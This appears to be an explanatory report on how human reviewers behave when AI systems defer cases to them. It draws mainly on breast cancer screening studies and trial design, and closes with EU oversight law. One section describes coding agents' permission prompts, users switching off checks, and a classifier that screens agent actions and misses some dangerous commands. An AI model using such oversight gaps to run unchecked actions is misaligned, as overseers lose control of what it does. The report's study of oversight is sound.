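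Rating two or three aspects out of ten would take a reviewer more than 20–30% of the work of rating all ten, because someone who judges only the evidence in a paper still has to read most of it. In the experiment, a language model extracted the human ratings from complete reviews, so nobody answered a partial request. The reviewers had considered the whole paper, and often its overall merit, before they commented on any one aspect. Tan and colleagues call this method an offline approximation. It doesn't show whether people would rate originality the same way if that were the only question. The clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues, who saw scores for some causes and a deferral message for others, are a reason not to assume that they would.

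### Software agents that ask permission

Some AI systems carry out programming tasks on a person's computer and ask for permission as they go. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's programming agent required approval by default for every file change and command, in effect a deferral rate of 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

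Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so the interruptions change the outcome only about once in every 33 requests. The approval rate doesn't measure whether people read the requests. Suppose two users each see 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous, and each approves 97%. The careful user refuses the 5 dangerous requests and another 25 that she doesn't want. The careless user refuses 30 for reasons unrelated to danger and approves nearly all of the dangerous ones.

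Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a command does, including matters of taste, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't by itself show that users approve commands carelessly.

Better evidence comes from planting a danger and counting how many people notice it. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and once per session the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

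Fatigue could produce this decline, but so could experience. Someone who has seen 50 safe requests in a row has good reason to expect another, as in the research on rare targets. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. Mistakes had little consequence for the testers because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so the 13.6% could be too low for ordinary users.

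Anthropic published these results in support of a new default, auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. This comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that also blocked many safe ones would score just as well.

The 116 commands that the classifier missed matter more for deferral, because those are the ones where a person could improve on the classifier. Testers refused 6 of them (about 5%), but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. As with the camera-trap images, people did worse than usual on the cases the machine got wrong.

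Reviewers who get too many requests can also stop reviewing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

In auto mode, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. That user has fewer requests to read and more reason to suspect each one, so she might well refuse more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers' 13.6% comes from sessions in which people approved routine commands by hand, so it doesn't measure how she would decide.

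## What has deferral done in breast cancer screening?

The most complete evidence on deferral comes from breast cancer screening, where caseloads are large enough for researchers to measure rare errors. Twelve German sites screened more than 460,000 women in about 20 months and found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000. At that rate, a study of 300 mammograms would contain about two cancers.

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) note that this doubles the labour on images that mostly show no cancer, which gives programmes a strong reason to try AI. Double reading also gives researchers two separate human decisions for each woman.

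Missed cancers also tend to be found later. Cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening are called interval cancers, and counting them helps to show how many cancers screening misses. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the German programme found only 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

An interval cancer can occur without anyone having made a mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists carefully re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of cases and found nothing in the rest.

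### A simulated delegation flow

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a workflow much like the one in the hospital example. Two thresholds again separate the examinations the model labels normal or suspicious from those it leaves to a radiologist, who doesn't see the score.

In practice, the radiologist would also read the suspicious examinations without help. If she was about to clear one, a warning (the "safety net") would prompt her to look again. In their simulation, the researchers assumed that she always accepted the warning, so the model's confident verdicts were final for both normal and suspicious examinations.

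The researchers tested this on 82,851 examinations from two sites whose data was not used to train the model, and weighted the examinations to match the mix in real screening.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Examinations settled as normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | All that it cleared |
| Flow, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
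| Flow, most automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Flow, most cancers found | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone was worse than a radiologist at finding cancers and clearing healthy women. It still improved the results in the main setting because it decided only the examinations on which it was confident, and it did better than radiologists on those. The last two rows show that a programme could move the thresholds to save more reading or find more cancers, but the setting that found the most cancers also flagged more healthy women than a radiologist would alone.

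The "cancers found" column counts only cancers that the two original readers and their colleagues caught between them. Cancers that everyone missed were not in the data, so the column does not show whether the flow would have found or cleared them. This makes radiologists look better than they are. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a British study with 39 months of follow-up, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%.

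Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among the examinations referred to the radiologist as in the whole caseload. This differs from the deferred pools described earlier because the flow removes confident positives as well as confident normals. If it removed only the normals, the remaining 37% of examinations would contain about 97% of the cancers, and cancer would be about 2.6 times as common in that group as in the whole caseload. A radiologist would face roughly that rate in practice, since she would read the suspicious examinations before seeing any warning.

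The human decisions came from ordinary practice without AI, so the simulation relies on the unchanged-reviewer assumption. Leibig and colleagues state that it did not account for how radiologists and the AI would interact. They argue that if radiologists corrected some of the model's errors, the results could only improve. But they acknowledge that radiologists might also reject correct warnings. The flow would then find fewer cancers than the table shows. Vara, the company that developed the system, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

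Later simulations have the same gap. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed CoDoC, which uses stored scores and clinicians' past decisions to learn when to rely on a model and when to defer to a clinician. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, in which sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

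### German radiologists with a label and a warning

A later version of the system went into use. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at the 12 German sites in the PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

The model tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening the images. It rated another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but displayed a warning only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. On the remaining 42% or so, it gave neither a tag nor a warning. A radiologist still decided every case, so the tags and warnings were selective advice. The radiologist could also infer from a missing tag that the model had not been confident enough to call the examination normal.

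The AI group consisted of examinations that at least one of the two readers had reported in the AI viewer. The rest formed the control group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists with AI found 17.6% more cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) than those without it, and they recalled about as many women for more tests. Before adjustment, the gain in detection was smaller and the recall rate was clearly higher with AI, so both results depend heavily on the adjustment.

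Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some read the examinations tagged normal in it, then switched to other software for the rest. They switched because the other software let them enlarge all four images at once, and because colleagues discussing a suspicious case could see one another's annotations more easily if they had all used the same viewer. This moved easy examinations into the AI group, which the researchers had not expected, so they had to replace their original analysis.

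The researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given the pair of readers and whether the model had tagged it as normal. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. The results held up in several checks, including one with a placebo in place of the AI. But no check can rule out an unrecorded influence, such as a radiologist switching viewers because an untagged image looked particularly worrying.

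More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, which means they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. With AI, screening found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, so it is unclear how much the additional detection improves health.

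### How the radiologists handled the label and the warning

The model rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious. Radiologists had judged 2,233 of these unsuspicious, so they saw a warning for each. They accepted 1,077 of the warnings and rejected 1,156. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the warnings (52%), although the simulation had assumed they would accept them all. Rejecting them may have been wise, since half of the accepted warnings did not lead to a recall, but it may also have led to deaths from missed cancers. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of the women whose warnings were rejected had cancer, and planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

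The 204 diagnoses are 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. According to Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That claim may slightly overstate the warning's benefit, because in more than half of the AI group, the other reader worked without AI and might have flagged some of the same women. Radiologists may also read less carefully the first time if they expect a warning to catch their mistakes, in which case they might have found some of these cancers had there been no warning.

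The normal tag could have the opposite effect and make radiologists too willing to clear a woman. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it may reduce false alarms through automation bias. The model also rated the control examinations, so the published counts allow a rough comparison between the two groups on the examinations it classified as normal.

| Per 1,000 examinations rated normal | With AI viewer | Without AI viewer |
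| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussed by several radiologists | 52 | 51 |
| Recalled | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancer found | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists who used the AI viewer did not recall fewer of these women, so the raw figures don't show the benefit that the researchers suggest. They did find fewer cancers, 20 among 154,891 examinations compared with 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. This difference is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the figures are not adjusted for which radiologists used the viewer. Still, it is what we would expect if the tag made some radiologists look less closely. Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall of about 16 cancers, the warning helped radiologists find many more than that.

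Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with neither tag nor warning, and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. The study did not measure times in the control group, so the shorter time on examinations tagged normal could come from the tag, easier images, or both.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. The saving in reading time would have been smaller, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination and 67 seconds on any other. In the AI group, where 59% of examinations were tagged, skipping them would have saved about 46% of the reading time.

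This imagined version would be a delegation flow, and it would change the mix of examinations radiologists see. In the AI group, they found cancer in about 1 in 155 women overall, but in about 1 in 64 of the examinations without a normal tag. The calculation therefore also assumes that radiologists would judge each examination the same way despite this change.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Radiologists could not choose when to use the AI. In the AI-supported group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in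 the Mammography Screening...*).

The AI triaged the exams and also helped radiologists read them. Radiologists could see the AI's score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn on these marks only after reading the images themselves. They were also instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

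Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the earlier analysis and with interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
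| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, close to the 45% that the design implies. If two radiologists read a tenth of the examinations and one reads the rest, 1,000 women need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. As in the German study, reading time probably fell by less, because most of the eliminated second readings were for women at low risk.

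The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would miss more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial narrowly met its standard but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

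Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. In the AI group, it was 338 out of 420. That group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but 420 were diagnosed in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of this gap could be chance. The rest would be cancers in the control group that were still undiagnosed after two years, including some that might never have caused harm. If the control group also had 420 cancers, its radiologists found 62% of them, well below the reported 73.8%.

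Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, which suggests that most were not harmless. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. False positives did not rise noticeably (a ratio of 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.11).

### What the trial can't separate

MASAI gives strong evidence for the AI-supported screening procedure as a whole, but it can't isolate how radiologists respond to abstention. The AI scored every examination. It also changed how many radiologists read a mammogram, what they knew before they opened it, where they looked, and, for the top 1% of scores, what they were supposed to decide.

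These changes could have opposite effects. A radiologist might read a low-scoring mammogram more carefully because she knows nobody else will check it, or less carefully because she knows the AI gave it a low risk score. The trial measured only the combined effect of the changes.

The mix of cases also changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening in Norway. If the share was similar in Sweden, about 1 in 18 women in the double-read group had a cancer that screening would find, compared with 1 in 156 in the whole AI arm.

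In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists given a cancer-rich list cleared far fewer healthy women, but in the Swedish MASAI trial the share of healthy women cleared (specificity) stayed the same. One possible reason is that nine tenths of the women in MASAI had only one reader, which left fewer chances for a false alarm. Another is that the MASAI radiologists knew from the score which women were at high risk, so the number of cancers would not have surprised them.

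*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) compares MASAI with two other prospective studies that used different designs. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two readers, and detection was about the same as with two radiologists (4% higher). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review calculates a pooled result for the three studies but advises against using it because they addressed different questions. None of the three had a group in which the AI withheld advice only on the cases that were hard for it.

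Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening. In 2025, the UK government announced a trial of about 700,000 women to test whether one specialist with AI can do work that now takes two.

In the British study with long follow-up, researchers ran Google's AI alongside normal work at 12 sites without letting it influence care. Its scores had shifted from those in the stored data, and the threshold had to be reset. If this happened in a programme that defers cases, it would change how many cases reviewers get, and which ones, even though no one had decided to change the rule.

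### Studies of uncertain mammograms

Two studies from late 2026 look more directly at uncertainty. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) reports on a system that divides its predictions into three zones. In two zones, the system labels a positive or negative prediction as reliable. In the third, it shows a message suggesting that radiologists rely on their own assessment, similar to the deferral messages discussed earlier.

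Average sensitivity was 61.7% without help, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones (93% in the summary at the top of Hall's article). These differences are very large, but the unaided figures suggest that the test was unlike real screening. When radiologists cleared a woman without help, they were right only 66.4% of the time. In a screening programme, where fewer than 1 in 100 women have cancer, they would be right more than 99% of the time even if they cleared everyone. The sample must have contained a large share of cancers.

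Hall does not report a separate result for the uncertain zone, which is the result relevant to abstention. The whole improvement could have come from radiologists following predictions the system labeled reliable. Manisha Bahl, a radiologist who worked on the study, said the study needs confirmation in larger reader studies and more diverse populations.

*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse of deferral, with the AI deciding the cases that radiologists were unsure about. Four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience each read 300 examinations, a fifth of which showed cancer. They recorded a first opinion, saw the AI's assessment and could then change their answer. They could use two of the standard categories to indicate uncertainty.

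| | Cancers found | Healthy cases cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists alone | 54.8% | 83.6% |
| Radiologists after seeing the AI's assessment | 59.0% | 82.4% |
| Same, with the AI deciding uncertain cases | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

Showing radiologists the AI's assessment helped only a little. Letting it settle the cases they were unsure about helped much more, which fits the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that assigning cases can work better than assisting with them. (The abstract credits the 91.1% to another arrangement, in which the more severe of the two verdicts stood, but the results table gives that one 81.5%.)

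The size of the improvement depends on how uncertain answers are counted. With the paper's other method, radiologists alone found 67.3% of the cancers and cleared 87.3% of the healthy cases. The rise in cancers found, to 70.5%, is no longer statistically significant, but the rise in healthy cases cleared, to 91.1%, still is.

The researchers also substituted the AI's verdict afterwards, so the radiologists didn't hand over any cases themselves. Individual radiologists' share of uncertain answers already ranged from 8.5% to 22.6%. If they knew that an uncertain answer would pass the decision to a machine, some might use it to get rid of difficult cases and others might avoid it altogether. The study also left out cases that experts had originally classed as "probably benign", which are likely to be among the hardest.

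### Where errors never come to light

A moderator who leaves up a harmful post, or a caseworker who turns down a valid claim, may never learn of the mistake. Neither field has an equivalent of an interval cancer, so nobody can work out a false negative rate the way the Swedish researchers did.

Random assignment can partly make up for this. Before they had followed anyone for two years, MASAI's researchers knew that AI-supported screening had found 338 cancers and standard screening 262. The two groups should have contained about the same number of cancers, so the difference suggested that standard screening had missed more. A platform could likewise assign posts at random to two flows and compare how many harmful ones each catches.

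This works only if someone can tell which flagged cases were truly positive. In screening, a biopsy can confirm this. For a disputed post or claim, the answer usually comes from another person, who may make the same mistakes as the first reviewer. If so, a workflow that made reviewers flag more harmless posts could appear to catch more harmful ones.

The German results also show how records from everyday use can mislead. A manager who compared recalls with and without the AI viewer would have concluded that using AI led to many more women being sent for further tests, because the radiologists and mammograms also differed between the two groups. Any organisation that lets reviewers choose when to use a model could make the same mistake, and would be unlikely to notice it without data on later outcomes.

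The evidence that automating easy cases is safe is even harder to apply to other fields. In the German AI group, radiologists found only about 1 cancer in every 7,700 examinations tagged normal, partly because so few of the women had cancer. They found those 20 cancers because they still read the images. If the model had cleared these women by itself, at least some of the cancers would probably have been found later, either as interval cancers or at the next screening. In a field without follow-up, the same 20 errors would never be recorded, and the model would appear to have made no mistakes.

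## How can a deferral flow be tested and designed around its reviewers?

The hospital can't predict from its stored labels how its clinicians will judge deferred scans, so it needs to run an experiment. It could collect scans that its model would defer and have four groups of clinicians read them under different conditions.

### A test with four groups

| Group | What the clinicians read | What they know about the model |
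| --- | --- | --- |
| No model | Deferred scans scattered through an ordinary caseload | Nothing |
| Silent deferral | Deferred scans only | Nothing |
| Message | Deferred scans only | The model deferred every scan |
| Message and prediction | Deferred scans only | The model deferred every scan, and what it would have predicted |

The hospital compares the groups only on the deferred scans, which are the same for everyone. The first group also reads other scans, which recreate the clinicians' usual mix of cases.

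The difference between the no-model and silent groups is the effect of reading deferred scans together, including any fatigue from having no easy ones in between. The difference between the silent and message groups is the effect of knowing that the model deferred. Adding the model's prediction shows whether seeing that prediction helps or misleads reviewers.

Comparing the no-model and message groups tests the unchanged-reviewer assumption for a flow in which reviewers are told that the model deferred. Suppose clinicians miss 20% of tumours with no model and 25% with the message. If the silent group misses 17%, the new mix of cases lowered the miss rate by 3 points and the message raised it by 8. The hospital should then change the message and keep the queue as it is. Without the silent group, the hospital would see only the 5-point rise.

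None of the experiments described so far had all four groups. Jabbour and colleagues had no silent group and always put the cases without AI first, Hemmer and colleagues gave their human-alone group different images, and Bondi and colleagues showed every version of the message to the same people. The hospital can avoid these problems by randomly assigning each clinician to one group and running all four over the same weeks. It should also use its real deferral rule, because a rule built from the true answers would pick different scans.

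Under selective advice, clinicians in the last three groups would read every scan and see the model's predictions on those it doesn't defer. It is harder to hide deferrals from the silent group in this setup, because clinicians who see a prediction on most scans will notice when one is missing. Comparing the silent and message groups would then mainly test the wording of the message.

### Counting misses and false alarms separately

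Suppose 10% of deferred cases are positive and the false negative rate rises from 31% to 42%, as it did among clinicians in the respiratory-failure study. In 1,000 deferred cases, reviewers would miss 42 positives instead of 31, but accuracy would fall by only 1.1 points. If false alarms fell by the same number, as in the first hospital example, accuracy would not change at all.

The hospital should also name its main outcome before it collects any data. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, so their study was not designed to detect the rise in missed treatments that it found. A new study could preregister the false negative rate as its main outcome and check whether the rise appears again.

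### How many cases does the test need?

The number of positive cases each group needs is approximately

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false negative rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. For a rise from 31% to 42%, this is 7.85 × (0.214 + 0.244) ÷ 0.0121, or about 300 independent decisions on positive cases per group.

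If 10% of deferred cases are positive, each group must judge about 3,000 deferred cases. In the hospital's pool, where 20% are positive, 1,500 would be enough. Detecting the 1.1-point fall in accuracy instead would require about 18,000 cases per group, assuming 10% are positive and the false positive rate stays at 15%.

Adding positive cases to the test would save work, but the test could then measure how reviewers respond to a mix of cases they will never see in practice. The mix can change how people judge cases, as it may have done for the radiologists who read a cancer-rich list.

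Repeated decisions by one clinician count for less than decisions by different clinicians, because someone who misses one tumour is more likely than average to miss another. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of positive cases each clinician judges and ρ measures how alike one clinician's decisions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.05.

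| Positive cases per clinician | Multiplier | Clinicians per group | Cases per clinician | Cases per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1.7 | 34 | 150 | 5,100 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 72 | 50 | 3,600 |

Recruiting many clinicians for a short session each is therefore more efficient, although short sessions reveal little about fatigue. The same problem arises when many clinicians judge the same few patients. Jabbour and colleagues allowed for both in their statistical models and used simulations to choose their sample size.

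A hospital that tests three differences at once should use a stricter significance level for each, which raises the number of independent positive decisions it needs per group from 300 to about 400. To show that its clinicians' decisions do not change, it needs more than a non-significant result. Ruling out a rise of more than 5 percentage points from 31% would take about 1,340 such decisions per group.

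Experiments of this size are easier to run online. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) planned to have 2,000 people judge 10 claims under each of four policies in the fact-checking experiment described earlier. That would be enough to detect a difference of 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. Few hospitals could recruit a tenth as many radiologists, so most would have to run a test jointly with other hospitals or collect part of the evidence after launch.

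### Monitoring after launch

A deferral flow collects people's answers only on the cases it defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that pass questions to busy experts, calls this feedback selective and delayed. The deferral rule by Mou and colleagues also gets no reviewer answer when the model keeps a case, so it carries forward whether the reviewer's last answer was right.

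The hospital can fill part of this gap by mixing some of the scans the model keeps into the clinician's queue. If it adds a random 5% of the 800, she reads 240 scans instead of 200. At the earlier reading speeds, the extra 40 scans add 80 minutes to her 1,200. The model wrongly flags 37 of the 800, so the sample would contain about two false alarms. But the model misses only 3 tumours, so the hospital would have to process about 6,700 patients before it could expect the sample to include a missed tumour.

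Checking a larger share of the doubtful scans helps. The hospital might sample 25% of scans with scores between 0.1 and 0.2, where it would expect most misses, and 2% of the others. To estimate the total number of errors, it would count each error found in the first group 4 times and each error found in the second 50 times.

These added scans should look the same as the deferred ones, so that clinicians don't assume unmarked scans are easy. The hospital could tell clinicians once that the queue is mostly deferred scans, with some checks mixed in.

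None of this shows how the clinicians would have judged the deferred scans without a model. To find out, the hospital could permanently send a random 5% of all scans to an ordinary list that clinicians read without the model. Of every 1,000 patients, 50 would go to this list. The model would have deferred about 10 of their scans, and about 2 of those 10 patients would have a tumour. Collecting 300 such tumour cases would take 150,000 patients, which is feasible for a national screening programme but not for one hospital.

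Having two clinicians independently read some of the deferred scans shows how far they agree and gives a rough count of the tumours that both missed. Suppose they read the same 200 scans, and biopsies confirm that each found 32 tumours, 26 of which were the same. If their misses are unrelated, the total is about 32 × 32 ÷ 26, or 39. They found 38 between them, so they probably missed one. But some tumours are hard for everyone, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a minimum. If 29 of the 32 had been the same, they would have found 35 between them and the estimate would also be 35, even if the scans contained 40.

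Following patients over time is the only way to find errors that the model and the reviewers all made. The hospital needs to follow the patients it cleared as well as those it flagged, and to record for each scan who decided, the model's score, the thresholds in force and the message on the screen. Otherwise, it can't link a tumour that appears two years later to the part of the flow that missed it.

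The hospital should track false negatives and false positives separately for each reviewer, but one batch of scans is too small to measure one person's error rates precisely. The clinician's false negative rate of 20% comes from only 40 tumours, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 35%, and a rise to 30% could easily be noise. The hospital can detect a change across the whole flow sooner by pooling the clinicians' results.

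The share of scans a clinician flags is a useful early warning because the hospital can measure it immediately. She normally flags 56 of 200, or 28%. If she became more reluctant to flag scans, missing 12 tumours and wrongly flagging 20 patients, she would flag 24%. A drop of that size over several batches would justify a closer look, although it wouldn't show whether her decisions had become worse.

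Simple attention checks are a poor substitute for these measures. Mou and colleagues found nine online image labellers who had passed the dataset's official checks, but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points in the second half of their session.

### Which remedies have people tried?

If testing or monitoring shows that reviewers respond badly to deferral, designers can change the flow in several ways, though few have direct evidence to support them.

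| Remedy | Evidence from people |
| --- | --- |
| Training on what abstention means | A short explanation, with no untrained group for comparison |
| Telling reviewers the make-up of the pool | Planned only in combination with automation |
| Balancing the queue | One experiment with galaxy images |
| Matching the policy to the user | Different responses to one policy, but no test of matching |
| Putting the reviewer's response into the rule | An online fact-checking experiment |

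The clinicians in the respiratory-failure study missed more treatments despite correctly answering a question about what a deferral meant. They might have missed even more without the explanation. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training, which nobody has yet tested for this purpose.

An exploratory comparison in their latest version gives some hope that training could help. When the model abstained, the false negative rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group had just 78 people, who were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the cause. If training does help, it should probably include practice cases that reveal the hidden prediction and the right answer afterwards, because people in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned what an AI's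 confidence meant when they got feedback on every judgement.

Pesenti and colleagues propose warning reviewers that deferred cases may come mostly from one class, but they did not test this. One of the four policies in the plan by Agarwal and colleagues is similar. The AI decides the claims on which it outperforms people, and participants judge the rest knowing only what share of those are true. No group judges the same claims without knowing the share, so the design can't isolate the effect of disclosing it. Such information may do harm, since radiologists' specificity fell in the experiment by Littlefair and colleagues. The hospital would also have to update the figure whenever it moved a threshold.

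Balancing the queue has better support, because people who sorted an evenly split pool of galaxies were more accurate overall than those who sorted an uneven one. But the hospital would have to decide what counts as balanced. To lower the share of tumours in its deferred pool from 20% to 15%, it would have to add about 133 randomly chosen scans that the model had kept. To match the 10% in its ordinary caseload, it would have to add all 800, so clinicians would be reviewing every scan. An even split would require 120 more scans with tumours, presumably old cases with known answers. Clinicians could get immediate feedback on those cases, but the added tumours could also lead them to flag too many healthy patients.

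The abstention policy can be matched to the reviewer, for example by letting the model abstain with confident reviewers but always advise hesitant ones. In the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, abstention seemed to make self-rated experts, but not other people, more willing to accept later advice. If each group had received the policy that suited it better, average acceptance would have been about 68% instead of 64%. This estimate is optimistic because the same data were used to choose the policies and measure their benefit. It also measures acceptance under selective advice, not the quality of decisions in a delegation flow.

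### Putting the reviewer's response into the rule

The simplest way to do this is to replace people's accuracy in the stored labels with their measured accuracy in the deferral flow. In the earlier example, that means using 73% instead of 80% for the 200 hard cases. Suppose the model is right on 75% of one half of those cases and 57% of the other. The hospital would defer all 200 if it used the 80% figure, but with 73% it would let the model decide the first half. That gives 75 + 73 = 148 correct answers instead of 146 and saves 100 reviews. Reviewers would then see a smaller, harder pool and might respond differently, so the hospital would have to measure their accuracy again.

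Agarwal and colleagues plan for a fuller version that also chooses what to tell people. They first estimate V(x), the chance that a person judges a claim correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. For this, 1,500 people each judge 30 claims with the AI's probability on the screen. The best achievable accuracy on such a claim is then the largest of three numbers:

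V(x), x and 1 − x

A deferral flow can ask a person, let the AI answer "true", or let it answer "false". If the AI gives "true" a probability of 90%, it would be right 90% of the time by giving that answer. If people who see that probability are right 88% of the time, perhaps because they stop checking, the AI should decide. At 54%, the AI would be right only 54% of the time, so a person who is right 70% of the time should decide.

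The same function shows when to make the message less precise. Suppose people are right 72% of the time when the AI says 30% or 70%, but 76% of the time when it says 50%, because they then look harder for evidence. If claims at 30% and 70% are equally common, the system can show "50%" for both and raise accuracy by 4 percentage points. The 50% figure is still accurate as an average across those claims. When the graph of V curves upwards, blending messages never helps, and people should see the exact probability on every claim they judge.

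The method assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way regardless of which other claims they see. This is a milder form of the unchanged-reviewer assumption. The plan's second round tests it by comparing people's accuracy under each policy with the accuracy V predicts. In the published experiment, nearly all of the gain came from automation. Pesenti and colleagues propose that deferral rules also account for how the mix of cases changes people's judgement. Neither of the rules that adapt to fatigue has been tested on people working with a model.

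### What does human-oversight law require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems used to decide on public benefits, as well as many medical devices, so a model that reads lung scans would probably qualify.

The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (Annex I), such as medical devices. Both dates appear in the law's official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

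Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For some products, the Commission may limit the Article 14 duties where existing product law protects people equally well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit its risks, its autonomy and its context. Those overseers must be able to:

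- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

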